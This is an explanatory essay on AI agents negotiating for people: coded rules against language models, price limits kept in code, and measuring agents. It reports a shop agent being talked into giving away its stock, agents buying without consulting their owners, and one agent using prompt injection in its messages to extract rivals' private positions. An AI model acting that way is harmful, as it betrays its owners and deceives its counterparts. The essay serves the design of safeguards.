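When everyone's interests can be expressed as rankings or numbers, it is usually better to have a program, rather than a language model, decide the deal. The book exchange meets this condition once people have ranked the books. Bayesian agents outperformed language models in the chip game, and a one-line rule of truthful bidding would have captured all the surplus in the one-shot auctions. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls allocation, the step that settles who gets what, the missing layer in the systems being built for commerce between agents.

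A language model could still ask people what they like to read, turn their answers into rankings and explain the result afterwards, while the algorithm makes the match. Unlike the price-schedule hybrids in the previous section, this hybrid can't lose an impatient seller, because the algorithm needs only one ranking from each person.

But advice to use a rule should specify which rule, because some do poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, 12 of 13 models beat the simple concession rules, and in the freight market, the fixed schedule lost money when it acted as a carrier.

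Purpose-built rules are hardest to justify when each negotiation is small or unusual, because someone has to define the possible deals, put numbers on them, write and test the program, and update it when conditions change. Suppose this costs a firm $20,000. If the program gains $2.50 per deal, about what Opus gained over Haiku, it needs 8,000 deals to pay for itself. In the synthetic freight market, the optimiser earned about $33 more per contract as a carrier than the best language model, so about 600 contracts would cover the cost.

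It would not be worth writing a special program to sell one broken bicycle. Project Deal's agents also handled things that a designer would be unlikely to anticipate, such as a free day with a colleague's dog. Two agents arranged the outing after a long discussion, and it took place.

Purpose-built programs can also fail when the setting changes. One of the learned programs in the freight market lost most of its contracts when shippers became scarce, and a company might not discover such a weakness until it had signed many contracts or lost a lot of business. A language model may also fail in a new setting, but it can at least read a message explaining what has changed.

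These programs are probably getting easier to write, since language models can now write much of the code. That helps least with finding out what the people involved want, which Project Swap identified as the main difficulty.

### Limits that belong in code

A model's instructions are a weak place to keep an important limit, because the other side can try to talk the model out of it. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shop agent in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). An earlier shop agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, needed little persuading. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the company as saying that Claudius offered prices on metal cubes without doing any research, so items with potentially high margins went for less than they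 cost.

A few lines of code can block any sale below cost and any purchase over budget. The check works even on strong models. In Erdogan and colleagues' haggling game, the program stopped Claude Sonnet 5 from accepting losing prices. But the limit has to be correct, and the freight rule's coded floor was $150 too low on a $2,000 route.

Limits such as a price floor also don't stop an agent from missing good deals. Anthropic reports that Claudius failed to accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

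Agents also need to protect private information. PYMNTS describes a competition led by MIT researchers, with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the strongest entrants used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to trick opposing models into revealing their private positions. If a company keeps its lowest acceptable price in a separate program that only approves or rejects each proposed price, the model has no minimum to reveal. The other side can still learn something from which offers fail, as in any negotiation. Keeping exact values private may also make a market more efficient, since full disclosure made most models' auctions worse.

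The hardest limit to set is when the agent must stop and ask its owner. In Project Deal, agents never consulted their owners, and Anthropic doesn't recommend using agents this way. Asking the owner first would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But answering questions takes time, and people use agents largely to save time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh decision quality against saved effort. A sensible compromise is to require approval above a certain price, or when the agent is unsure whether its owner would want the item.

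Anthropic appears to be working on the same questions. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company has asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has also considered how often agents should check with their users and how suspicious they should be of other agents, and has explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

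### What to measure before delegating

The first test should be whether the agent understands its owner, and Project Swap's method for this is easy to copy. After the interview, the owner ranks ten possible deals, and the agent ranks the same ten without seeing the owner's ranking. The score is the percentage of pairs of deals that both rank in the same order. A score near 61% suggests that the agent needs a longer interview, or at least that it should have to ask the owner before committing to a deal.

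User satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. Project Deal's participants were about as satisfied with Haiku as with Opus, although Haiku got them worse prices. A better measure is the share of the range between the two sides' limits that the agent captures, counting failed talks as zero and loss-making deals as negative. The other side's limit is usually unknown outside a laboratory, but the agent can be tested against simulated counterparts whose limits are known.

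It takes many deals to detect a model's effect on price. Anthropic estimated this effect using all 782 deals from its four markets, and the estimates of about $2.50 still had a margin of error of $2 or more. A person in Project Deal took part in about five deals per market, too few to judge an agent's bargaining when the items are all different. Most users will therefore have to depend on tests by someone else.

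A firm that makes thousands of similar deals can test a model itself, and should compare it with a simple bargaining rule. If the rule does as well, using it can save money and make offers more predictable. The test also needs several kinds of opponents, including some that lie or try prompt injection, because how well an agent's manner works can depend on whom it faces. In the MIT competition, an agent built only for winning did badly because the others kept walking away from it, while warm agents did well. In Project Swap, tough agents had a small advantage.

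### Who loses when one side has the better agent

In Project Deal's mixed markets, people with Haiku agents lost money to people with Opus agents. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus agents traded with each other. These averages cover different items, so the $5.55 gap overstates how much better Opus bargained. Losing a few dollars this way may still be better than spending an evening haggling or not selling the item at all.

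But the losses would add up for someone who used a weaker agent to negotiate rent, insurance and salary, and that person might never find out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could make inequality worse. Better agents could also reduce inequality by negotiating for people who never had time to argue with a phone company, though this benefit may last only until the company buys a stronger agent.

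If everyone upgrades, most of the price advantage disappears, as the two effects of Opus showed, and each side has paid for a better model mainly to avoid falling behind. Changing the trading procedure would avoid some of this. Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a way to divide resources fairly, but the type of auction matters. The one-shot auction of Erdogan and colleagues could still reward a trader for misstating what an item is worth to it. Under top trading cycles, a trader gains nothing by misstating its preferences, so a weaker agent would put a person at a disadvantage only if it understood their taste in books less well.
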